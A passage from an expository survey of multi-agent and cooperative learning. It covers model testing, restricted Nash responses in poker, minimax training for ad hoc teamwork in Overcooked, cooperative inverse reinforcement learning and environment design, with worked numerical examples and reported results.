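4. Fit a skew-normal curve, which is a bell curve that can lean to one side, to these values. Divide its height at the observed T by its height at the peak, and reject the model if the result is below 0.01.

The ratio in the last step only approximates a p-value. For a symmetrical bell curve, the ratio falls below 0.01 about three standard deviations from the centre, and a value at least that far out occurs by chance about 0.24 per cent of the time. But a learner that repeats the test after every action has many chances to raise a false alarm.

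Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the method on partners who ignored the learner and chose actions using a new random set of probabilities in each round. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds, half with a correct model and half with a wrong one, and measured how often the test result was correct. When the test used good scores, its result was correct in nearly 100 per cent of rounds, even with 20 possible actions. Reducing the number of imaginary sequences from 50 to 10 lowered average accuracy to about 90 per cent. A score based only on how often the partner chose each action was very poor at detecting wrong models, because over time these partners all chose every action about equally often.

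The test was less reliable with partners who responded to the learner. It still usually accepted correct models, but it did not consistently reject wrong ones. Some of these partners followed decision trees, in which each branch depends on what the learner has done. If the model is wrong only about a branch that the learner's actions never reach, the data contain no evidence of the error. The hare hunter whose partner always matches its choice keeps its false belief for the same reason.

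When the researchers made the learner act at random, the test detected many more of the wrong models, especially for partners controlled by decision trees. The test remained fairly inaccurate for partners controlled by neural networks, partly because some of the wrong models gave almost the same probabilities as the true ones. Those errors may not matter much if the learner only needs to act well. Acting at random can also lead to worse results, so the learner has to weigh the harm from testing its model against the harm from relying on a false one.

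### Trusting a model with probability p

A learner that rejects its model still has to act. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that it could look for another model or fall back on a maximin strategy, which has the best worst-case payoff. The maximin strategy makes no use of whatever the model got right. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, propose a compromise for two-player zero-sum games. The restricted Nash response assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the learner most. The learner chooses the strategy σ that maximises

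p × u(σ, model) + (1 − p) × min over σ′ of u(σ, σ′),

where u is the learner's expected payoff and σ′ can be any strategy for the opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a model might predict that the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the solution depends on p as follows:

| p | Learner's strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss in the worst case |
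|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy keeps two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss does better against the model. The learner can therefore choose p by deciding how much it is willing to lose, without knowing how likely the model is to be right.

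They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They recorded each of seven poker programs playing up to five million hands against an opponent that called and raised at random, so as to see the program in as many situations as possible. From these hands they built a model of each program, then computed a best response to that model in a simplified version of the game. They also computed a restricted Nash response to each program, choosing p so that the worst-case loss was about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

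The next table compares the results for three of the seven programs with those for a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium. Each cell gives the average winnings against the modelled program, followed by the average against the seven other opponents in the tournament.

| Modelled program | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
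| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| S1239 | 106 / −11 | 111 / 52 | 70 / 54 |

The best response to A60, a weak program, won very large amounts from it but lost heavily to almost everyone else. The restricted response gave up most of those winnings and roughly broke even against the others. Against S1239, the restricted response won slightly more than the best response. This was possible because the best response was optimal only against an approximate model in a simplified game.

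The near-equilibrium strategy did better on average against the other opponents in all seven cases, including the four not shown here. A restricted response is therefore worth using only if the learner has a reasonable chance of meeting the program it modelled, or a similar one. Johanson and colleagues found such similarities in practice. They gave a learner four restricted responses and let it switch between them according to how much each had won so far. In matches of 1,000 hands against two independently developed programs it had not modelled, this learner won more than the near-equilibrium strategy. A learner that switched between four best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

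This worst case may be far too pessimistic outside zero-sum games, because a partner who wants to cooperate is unlikely to do whatever would hurt the learner most. In the stag hunt, the worst partner always hunts hare, so the learner hunts hare unless p is above 3/4, even if its model predicts that its partner will always hunt stag.

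## Minimax training against uncertain partners

Minimax training limits the uncertainty set to a collection of plausible, well-meaning partners and trains the learner for the worst mixture of them before it meets anyone. Researchers call cooperation with unfamiliar partners ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind it: the learner cannot agree on a plan with its partners beforehand, it cannot change how they behave, and everyone shares a common objective, although partners may have other goals too.

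### Agents that cooperate best with themselves

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing with copies of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested this method on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it, and the team earns 20 points for each soup. Self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves but much worse with a human proxy, a model trained by behavioural cloning on recorded human play. Agents trained in a population of other agents had the same problem.

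In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that has planned for the worst case. When two players share a payoff, one player's mistake hurts both. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent picks the branch that could yield 8, but its partner fails to choose the matching action and the pair gets 1, the worst possible result.

Agents trained with a clone of human play, made from data separate from the proxy's, did better with the proxy than self-play agents did. The same pattern appeared with real people, though it was weaker. But the clone was an inaccurate model of the proxy, and a planner that relied on it sometimes got stuck and could do much worse than one that had the exact model of its partner.

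Newer methods do better, but most tests are still narrow. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners, and almost all of these papers keep the kitchen the same. Their method, CECP, trains a set of partners across many randomly generated kitchens, then trains the learner with them across the same range of kitchens. In tests with 73 people, CECP earned a higher reward than five other agents in two kitchens that it had never seen. Methods trained in a single kitchen failed when tested with AI partners in 100 other new kitchens. The tests with people are fairly small. *CooT* (2025), for example, compared four agents by having them play with 36 people.

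CECP draws its training partners at random. Minimax training instead chooses how often the learner practises with each partner.

### Three policies and two partners

Suppose a cook may meet a strong partner or a weak one and has three policies. Divide relies on the partner for half the steps, Solo does everything alone, and Cover divides the work but steps in when the partner is slow. The best achievable payoff is 10 with the strong partner and 2 with the weak one. The cook's regret with a given partner is the best achievable payoff with that partner minus the payoff the cook gets.

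| Policy | Strong partner | Weak partner | Average | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Solo | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Cover | 8.5 | 1 | 4.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

A learner that considers the two partners equally likely picks Divide. A learner that maximises its worst payoff (maximin utility) picks Solo, and one that minimises its largest regret (minimax regret) picks Cover. If the learner knew the probability of meeting the strong partner, Divide would be best above 40 per cent, Solo below about 15 per cent, and Cover in between.

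Mirsky and colleagues note that uniform priors over partner types are common. Under a uniform prior, the weight on each kind of partner depends on how many of that kind are on the list. With nine weak partners and one strong one, an agent using this prior would pick Solo instead of Divide. Duplicates don't affect either minimax criterion, because they don't change the worst case.

Maximin utility has a different weakness. If the list also includes a partner with whom every policy earns nothing, all three policies have a worst payoff of zero, so maximin utility ranks them equally. Minimax regret still selects Cover, because every policy has zero regret with that partner.

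### Choosing the worst prior

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies these criteria to Markov games in which players may see only part of the state. A scenario σ specifies how many seats are filled by copies of the learner and which partners from a fixed population fill the rest. With ten partners in the population, a two-player game has 11 scenarios, one for each partner and one in which the learner plays with itself. The utility U(π, σ) is the average total reward of the learner's copies when they follow policy π in scenario σ.

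An imaginary adversary chooses a prior β, which gives each scenario a probability. Maximin utility solves

max over π of min over β of Σ_σ β(σ) U(π, σ).

If U*(σ) is the highest achievable utility in scenario σ, minimax regret solves

min over π of max over β of Σ_σ β(σ) [U*(σ) − U(π, σ)].

Villin and colleagues prove that the maximin game has a value, meaning that the result is the same whichever side commits first, and that the same holds for regret. The cooks example shows why this requires randomisation. If the learner commits first to a single policy, its best choice is Cover, which limits its regret to 1.5. If the adversary commits first, its best prior gives the strong partner a probability of 40 per cent, and Divide and Cover then both have an expected regret of 1.2. The learner can reduce its expected regret from 1.5 to 1.2 with either partner by choosing Divide 20 per cent of the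 time and Cover 80 per cent.

The general proof treats every randomised policy as a mixture of deterministic ones. The expected payoff is then linear in the mixture's weights and in the prior, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies if the population and the length of the game are finite. The proof works when the learner controls one player. If copies of the learner control several players, it requires all the copies to draw the same deterministic policy. For example, two copies that must choose the same side of a road always succeed if they share one coin toss, but only half the time if each tosses its own. When copies randomise independently, the payoff is no longer linear in the weights, so the proof does not hold as written.

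### Gradient descent-ascent

To find a solution, Villin and colleagues adjust the policy and the prior in turn:

1. Start with a random policy and give every scenario the same probability.
2. Measure the policy's utility in each scenario. For the regret version, subtract it from the best achievable utility.
3. Shift the prior towards scenarios with low utility or high regret, and adjust it so that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one.
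4. Change the policy slightly to raise its expected utility under the current prior.
5. Repeat, then return the policy and prior from a randomly chosen round.

Suppose the cook switches to the best policy in each round instead of changing gradually, and the prior's step size is 0.03. In the utility version, the cook starts with Divide, and the probability of the strong partner falls from 50 to 35 per cent. The cook switches to Cover, and two more updates lower the probability to 12.5 per cent. The cook then switches to Solo and stays with it while the probability falls to zero.

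In the regret version, each round of Divide lowers the probability of the strong partner by 3 percentage points, and each round of Cover raises it by 0.75 points. The probability settles near 40 per cent, with about four rounds of Cover for every round of Divide. Returning the policy from a random round therefore produces roughly the 80–20 mixture of Cover and Divide that solves the game.

The known convergence guarantee covers standard softmax policies in scenarios where the learner controls one agent. When a scenario includes several copies of the learner, Villin and colleagues keep the other copies fixed at earlier versions of the policy during training, which only approximates the single-learner case.

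### Partners outside the training set

Solving the game guarantees the best possible worst case among the training scenarios. Villin and colleagues extend this guarantee to new partners who resemble the training partners. The distance between two partners is the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities, in the state where that sum is largest. If one partner cooperates half the time and another 75 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.5.

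Suppose that every new scenario is within ε of a training scenario. If the game lasts T steps and no reward is larger than r in size, the worst payoff with the new partners is at least

(worst payoff in training) − εT²r/2.

For regret, the extra loss is at most twice as large. The allowance grows with the square of the game's length, because a small difference in a partner's behaviour affects both the current reward and all later states. In a 200-step cooking game with rewards of 20, an ε of 0.01 gives an allowance of 4,000, which is what a team would earn by delivering a soup at every step. The bound shows that very similar partners lead to similar results, but it gives no useful guarantee for a game of this kind.

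The average payoff has no stronger guarantee. Everyone the learner meets after training could resemble the worst partner in the training set.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The nine training partners included one that always defected, one that copied the learner's last action and one that chose at random. The researchers then tested the policies with 512 new partners, each within 0.5 of a training partner.

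| Training method | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform population | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Fictitious play | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| Random actions | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

(Here fictitious play means training with earlier versions of the learner's own policy.)

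Self-play and fictitious play did worse than random actions on all three measures. Each minimax method did best on the measure it was designed for. The theoretical bound was too loose to be useful, even in this short game. With ε = 0.5, T = 3 and r = 5, it allows a loss of 11.25 from a worst payoff of 3, although no payoff can be negative.

With the training partners, the uniform method averaged 8.54, higher than the two robust methods, minimax regret (8.23) and maximin utility (7.69). With the new partners, maximin utility had the highest average, but this result probably depends on which partners the researchers generated.

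The maximin policy mostly defects. Two copies of it earn 3 each instead of the 12 they could have earned by cooperating, so its largest regret is 9. Villin and colleagues explain that the adversary kept pairing the learner with a constant defector, so the learner never found out how to respond to a partner who cooperates. Much of this loss was avoidable, because a learner that defects against a cooperator in the first round has already earned 5 and could then try cooperating without lowering its worst payoff of 3.

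### Results in Melting Pot cooking

The larger test used Collaborative Cooking, a version of Overcooked. It is part of Melting Pot, a suite for testing how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. The cooks make tomato soup, see only the area around them, and each receive a reward of 20 when either delivers a soup. To obtain varied partners, Villin and colleagues trained ten programs in separate groups. The programs differed in how much weight they gave the other player's reward and in how averse they were to losses. For testing, the researchers trained ten more partners in the same way with a different random seed, and also used Melting Pot's own partners.

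Each cell below gives the average payoff followed by the worst, combined over two kitchens and averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Training partners | New partners | Melting Pot partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 267 / 225 | 196 / 66 | 274 / 225 |
| Minimax regret | 232 / 144 | 172 / 65 | 207 / 149 |
| Uniform population | 210 / 97 | 151 / 34 | 172 / 106 |
| Fictitious play | 130 / 0 | 152 / 17 | 122 / 41 |
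| Self-play | 125 / 16 | 117 / 7 | 101 / 29 |

The minimax methods did better than the uniform method on average as well as in the worst case. This is surprising because the uniform method directly maximises the average over the training scenarios, so no other method could have beaten it on that average if training had reached the optimum. Its policy was evidently still far from optimal after 40 million steps, and in one kitchen it earned almost nothing in at least one scenario.

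Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing prior works like a curriculum, giving the learner more practice where it is doing badly. This benefit is separate from the minimax guarantee, and longer training might reduce it. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from planning for the worst case.

Maximin utility's worst payoff fell from 225 with the training partners to 66 with the new ones, even though the researchers produced both groups in the same way. The largest regret was about 266 in both groups, so some of the fall may be because the worst new partner was less capable. All the partners were programs, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with people.

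### Which partners to include

The main objection to minimax training is that its guarantee covers only the partners in the training population and others similar to them. Suppose the cook may also meet a proud partner who stops working whenever someone steps in. With this partner, Divide earns 6 and Cover earns nothing. A cook trained with only the strong and weak partners would still choose Cover most of the time, and nothing in its training would reveal the danger.

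An adversary could instead search for new partners, but *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) points out that rewarding it for low joint payoffs encourages sabotage. Rewarding it for the learner's regret excludes partners whom nobody can work well with, but not those who use a secret handshake. Such a partner works well with anyone who gives the right signal and obstructs everyone else, so a learner that doesn't know the signal has high regret.

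Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, search for new partners who cause high regret but remain competent. Their method rewards a partner for the learner's regret plus λ times the payoff that the partner could achieve with its best possible teammate. If the best team earns R_max, and the lowest payoff any partner could produce with the current learner is R_min, a partner that maximises this reward can achieve at least

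λ/(λ + 1) × R_max + 1/(λ + 1) × R_min

with its best teammate. If R_max is 100 and R_min is 0, λ = 1 guarantees 50 and λ = 4 guarantees 80.

This guarantee applies only from the start of the game. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but shuts down if anyone comes too close. The robot counts as competent because its ideal teammate keeps away, but once it shuts down, nobody can finish a dish. ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from later states, including those the partner reaches with the learner. In a small game with a sabotage action, partners trained only on regret measured from the start chose sabotage with near certainty in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partner almost never chose it.

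ROTATE was tested on a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, and it had the highest average score on all but one kitchen. In that kitchen, where each cook can make soup almost independently, a method that generated partners to minimise the learner's payoff scored highest. The same method did worst on the foraging game and in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone. Maximin utility did well in Villin and colleagues' cooking test, where the adversary could only choose among partners already trained to cook, but it seems much less reliable when the adversary can generate new partners.

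Even competent partners can make worst-case training unproductive. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which two agents simultaneously choose between two objects and succeed only if they choose differently. If one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no policy can succeed with both. An adversary could keep choosing such partners without teaching the learner anything. ROTATE therefore uses regret to create partners but trains the learner on a uniform sample of all those created so far.

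To prevent sabotage, Chaudhary and colleagues instead train a generative model on recorded play by cooperative agents, freeze it, and use an adversary to search for the partners it can produce that cause the most regret. They report better results than five earlier methods in tests with people. But the frozen model limits the search to partners resembling those in its data. The method can also underestimate the best payoff achievable with a partner, because it estimates that payoff by pairing the partner with a copy of itself. In the two-object task, a partner that always takes the first object fails with its copy, so the adversary gains nothing by selecting it, even though other teammates could work with it perfectly.

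Varied behaviour alone doesn't guarantee a good population. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each method's population behaved in the same situation. The average difference was 0.30 for CECP's partners and 0.43 for those of CoMeDi, an earlier method that trains partners to be incompatible with one another. CECP still did better with people. But CECP also trained in many kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the partners.

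*JaxAHT* (2026) compared methods across five tasks, with equal training budgets for methods of the same kind and separate tuning for each method. No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, CoMeDi and fictitious co-play were the strongest overall. Fictitious co-play builds its population simply by training agents from different random starting points and saving copies at several stages. Its strong results suggest that earlier comparisons may have overstated the benefits of more elaborate ways of generating partners.

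### Estimating regret and limiting the cost

Minimax regret also depends on knowing the best achievable payoff with each partner. The usual estimate comes from training a separate agent with that partner, but *JaxAHT* found that agents trained with many partners sometimes beat these estimates. Underestimating the best payoff with a difficult partner can make the learner neglect that partner. In the cooking example, suppose the learner thinks the best payoff with the weak partner is 1 when it is actually 2. Divide's largest estimated regret falls from 2 to 1 while Cover's stays at 1.5, so the learner switches to Divide and earns nothing with the weak partner.

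This may be one reason maximin utility beat minimax regret in the Melting Pot test. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best payoffs were too rough. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also reports better results with a human proxy in all five test kitchens when training used payoffs instead of regret. Neither result shows that payoffs are the better criterion when the learner can measure regret accurately.

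The average payoff lost to robustness depends on how common the worst partners are. If only 10 per cent of partners are weak, Divide earns 9 on average, Cover 7.75 and Solo 2.9. A designer with some knowledge of the population can reduce this loss by restricting the adversary to plausible priors, an option that Villin and colleagues mention but do not test. If the designer is sure that at least 30 per cent of partners are strong, then in the worst remaining case Cover earns 3.25, Divide 3 and Solo 2.3, so Cover is now the maximin-utility choice. But if the true share of strong partners is only 10 per cent, Cover earns 1.75, less than the 2.1 Solo would have earned.

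## Learning a partner's goal while acting alongside them

A cook trained for uncertain partners already knows that the team's goal is to deliver soup, but a learner may also have to discover the goal from a partner who knows it and wants help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The person observes θ at the start, while the machine, the learner, knows only how likely each value is. They then act together, and each sees what the other does.

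The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the learner a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is rewarded directly. Standard IRL leaves out teaching because it assumes that demonstrators do the task as well as they can, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a robot where the spare coffee is kept.

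In one example, two players, a person and a learner, make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the learner makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the learner expects the person to maximise the value of the first two items. If the person makes two paperclips, the learner concludes that θ is above one half and makes 90 more paperclips. If the person makes one of each, the learner concludes that paperclips and staples are equally valuable and makes 50 of each.

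If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and lead the learner to make 90 more, for a total of 47.84. One of each is worth only 1, but the learner then makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. So the person does better by making one of each, as is true whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Acting as an expert is not always the best way to teach, even when the learner expects expert behaviour. Teaching raises the average total only slightly in this example, from 69 to about 69.3.

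Games in which several agents have private information can take doubly exponential time to solve. This game is easier because θ is the only private information, so a single imaginary planner who doesn't know θ can plan for both players. The planner needs only the current state and the learner's belief about θ to choose optimally. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the planner chooses at each step an action for the learner and a rule giving the person's action for each value of θ. If the person has five possible actions and θ has ten possible values, there are still almost ten million such rules.

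This plan is best only if both players follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real machine would also have to handle uncertainty about the person's strategy.

### Literal and pedagogic behaviour

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study a learner that may be wrong about whether the person is teaching. They distinguish two kinds of person and two kinds of learner:

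- A literal person pursues the goal directly.
- A literal learner infers the goal by assuming that the person is literal.
- A pedagogic person chooses behaviour that would inform a literal learner.
- A pedagogic learner infers the goal by assuming that the person is pedagogic.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, had already modelled teachers this way. In their model, a teacher gives demonstration j with probability proportional to P(R | j)^α, where P(R | j) is the probability a literal learner would assign to the true reward R after seeing j. A larger α means the teacher favours informative demonstrations more strongly.

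Milli and Dragan describe a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and tries to learn whether the grass is off limits. If the grass is open, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both take the pavement. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and the person takes the pavement. A literal learner thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the grass is open, but a pedagogic learner is certain that it is off limits.

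To attach payoffs to these beliefs, suppose that the robot can then cross the grass, which is worth 3 if the grass is open and −1 if it is off limits, or stay on the pavement, which is worth 0. A literal learner always crosses, because a one-in-three chance is enough to make crossing worthwhile. A pedagogic learner crosses only if the person did. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
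|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic learner | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four payoffs have the same order in every game with a shared payoff. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the literal and pedagogic learner, and U their shared payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Only two of these inequalities are needed to compare the two mismatched pairs:

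1. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal person would.
2. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because a literal learner's policy is the best response to a literal person.

A learner that interprets a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that interprets a literal person as a teacher. This holds even if the person doesn't teach optimally, as long as their teaching doesn't make a literal learner do worse. But the learner must respond optimally to the kind of person it expects, so its model of that kind of person has to be right.

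The result supports literal interpretation for its better worst-case payoff, which is 1 in the example, compared with 0.75 for the pedagogic learner. Other criteria can favour the pedagogic learner. In the example, its average payoff is higher if more than a third of people teach, and its largest regret is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the literal learner.

### How people taught

To test the ranking, Milli and Dragan used data from one experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. Sixty people moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that they would also receive the points of someone who would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid. This group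 was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

The learner had to identify the reward function from the demonstrations. As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic learner did significantly worse with the literal group than a literal learner did with the teaching group. Surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner when both learned from the teaching group, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic learner did better than the literal learner in simulations where teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the model was evidently wrong about how real people teach.

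Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group had behaved literally, since the pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of the group better than the literal model did. When they simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But the pedagogic learner would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too. A mixture of the two models predicted people's moves far better, but giving it to the pedagogic learner did not improve its inferences.

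A model that predicts behaviour better can lead to worse inferences about goals. In an example from Milli and Dragan, people with goal A choose action 1 two-thirds of the time and action 2 otherwise, while people with goal B choose action 3 two-thirds of the time and action 2 otherwise. A learner that knows these rates and considers the goals equally likely gives each goal a probability of 50 per cent after seeing action 2. A learner that also considers the goals equally likely, but wrongly thinks people with goal B choose action 2 two-thirds of the time, gives goal B a probability of 67 per cent. This is the correct probability because goal B is actually twice as common as goal A in the data, and the learner's error about behaviour happens to cancel its error about how common the goals are.

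### Changing the choices a partner faces

A learner that acts alongside its partner can affect which choices the partner has, as well as interpret the choices it makes. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies this over a series of episodes. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy. The partner, who knows the shared reward, sees this policy and responds. The partner then faces a single-agent problem whose transition dynamics depend on the learner's policy, so the learner can change its policy to see how the partner behaves in a different environment.

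Suppose that the partner's policy π₂ is an optimal response to the learner's policy π₁. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under these two policies, and P_b the matrix if the partner takes action b for one step instead. A reward function r, which gives each state a number, is feasible exactly when

(P − P_b)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

in every state and for every action b. Here (I − γP)⁻¹ r lists the value of each state, so the condition says that no other action would lead to a better next state on average. After several episodes, r must satisfy the condition for all the policies and responses so far. New episodes can shrink the feasible set, but they can never rule out constant rewards or positive affine rescalings of the true reward.

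Suppose the partner can go to one of three rooms, worth 0, 6 and 10, and the learner knows every value except the 6. If all three rooms are open, the partner always goes to the best one, so the learner finds out nothing more about the middle room however long it watches. The learner could instead offer a choice between the middle room and a gamble that leads to the best room with probability p and to the worst room otherwise. If the partner chooses the middle room when p = 0.5, that room is worth at least 5. If the partner chooses the gamble when p = 0.75, the middle room is worth at most 7.5. By choosing p to halve the remaining range each time, the learner can narrow the range to about 0.01 in ten episodes.

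Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a single episode can in principle identify the reward up to positive affine rescaling, if the partner responds optimally and the learner can create any transition dynamics for the partner. They describe the assumption about dynamics as very strong. The learner must also choose the right policy, which requires already knowing the reward. In the example, one episode could settle the value of the middle room only if p were exactly 0.6 and the partner's response revealed indifference. The theorem is therefore more useful for checking a guess about the reward than for finding it.

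Their algorithm does not rely on this assumption. In each episode, the learner takes the following steps:

1. Commit to a policy and observe the partner's full response.
2. Add the feasibility conditions for this response to those from earlier episodes.
3. Draw a random vector c and use linear programming to find the feasible reward r that maximises c·r, with the rewards non-negative and summing to one. If r is constant, draw c again.
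4. Find the best joint policy for r, and commit to the learner's part of it in the next episode.

The average regret converges to zero if the partner breaks ties at random and, whenever a guess leads to a suboptimal joint policy, has an optimal response that the guess cannot explain. The learner then eventually sees evidence against any such guess. This rules out the trap in the stag hunt with the matching partner, where the learner's false belief led to behaviour that confirmed that belief.

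If the partner is Boltzmann-rational, the learner uses Bayesian inference to estimate the reward and the rationality parameter β together. Planning also becomes harder, because the best policy to commit to may depend on the starting state. Standard planning methods rely on one policy being best from every state, so Kleine Büning and colleagues use approximations.

### The Maze-Maker experiment

In Maze-Maker, the two agents control a cart on a 7×7 grid with a locked door between every pair of neighbouring cells. At each step, the learner unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the partner tries to move it in one of four directions. The grid contains three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once the cart reaches them. Only the partner knows where the rewards are. The 49 positions and eight combinations of remaining rewards give 392 states.

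Kleine Büning and colleagues compared their interactive method with standard IRL, which used only the partner's responses to the learner's initial random policy. With an optimal partner, the interactive learner's regret per episode was much lower after a few episodes. They also tested a Boltzmann-rational partner with β = 10. The learner did not know this value and saw only samples of the partner's behaviour. Repeated samples from one environment improved the standard learner's estimate, but samples from new environments helped much more. The results were similar in randomly generated problems with 200 states.

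These experiments show that varied environments reduce ambiguity, but the partner always followed the behavioural model that the learner assumed, so they don't test what happens when that model is wrong. In the example with three rooms, suppose that the partner is wary of gambles and treats a probability p as if it were p². It will then choose the gamble only if 10p² is more than 6, which means p is above about 0.77. The learner will conclude that the middle room is worth about 7.75, and every choice the partner makes will fit this conclusion. The learner will then prefer the middle room to a 70 per cent chance of the best one, although the gamble is worth 7 on average and the middle room only 6.

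The partner may also have a different goal from the learner. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, give the example of a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, which share the goal of avoiding a collision but are going to different places. Their algorithm has an inner loop that fits the partner's reward to the interactions so far, and an outer loop that adjusts the learner's policy to increase the learner's own reward. They prove the algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of outer iterations. The method still assumes that the partner acts as the fitted game predicts, so the same kind of error can occur.

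### Choosing environments for a demonstrator

A learner that only watches can also benefit from varied environments if it can choose where the demonstrations take place. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment T that achieves

max over T of min over π of E_R[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

Here V(π, R, T) is the value of policy π in environment T under reward R, V* is the highest achievable value, and the average is over the learner's current beliefs about R. The learner picks the environment where it expects to lose the most value from not knowing the reward, even when it follows the best policy given its beliefs. If that loss is zero in every available environment, the learner knows enough to act optimally in all of them.

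The researchers tried this in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, showing the learner two demonstrations in each layout. In a fixed layout, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never discovered the other two. When the learner chose the layouts itself, it found all the goals and all the lava after three layouts. Three random layouts did not reveal all the goals, and some random layouts had no route to any goal.

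They also tested a larger version of the method on simulated control tasks, giving each learner 50 demonstrations. The table shows scores in new environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
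| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments worked better than using only one in all four tasks. But in Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments worked about as well as chosen ones, so variety seems to have mattered more than selection. In Swimmer, behavioural cloning scored 130 without inferring a reward.

### When the demonstrator is more random than assumed

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds guarantees about how many demonstrations a learner needs when it chooses the environments. The guarantees assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known degree of randomness. The learner first uses each available environment in turn. Once its estimate is reliable enough, it picks the environment that would reveal the most about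 the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

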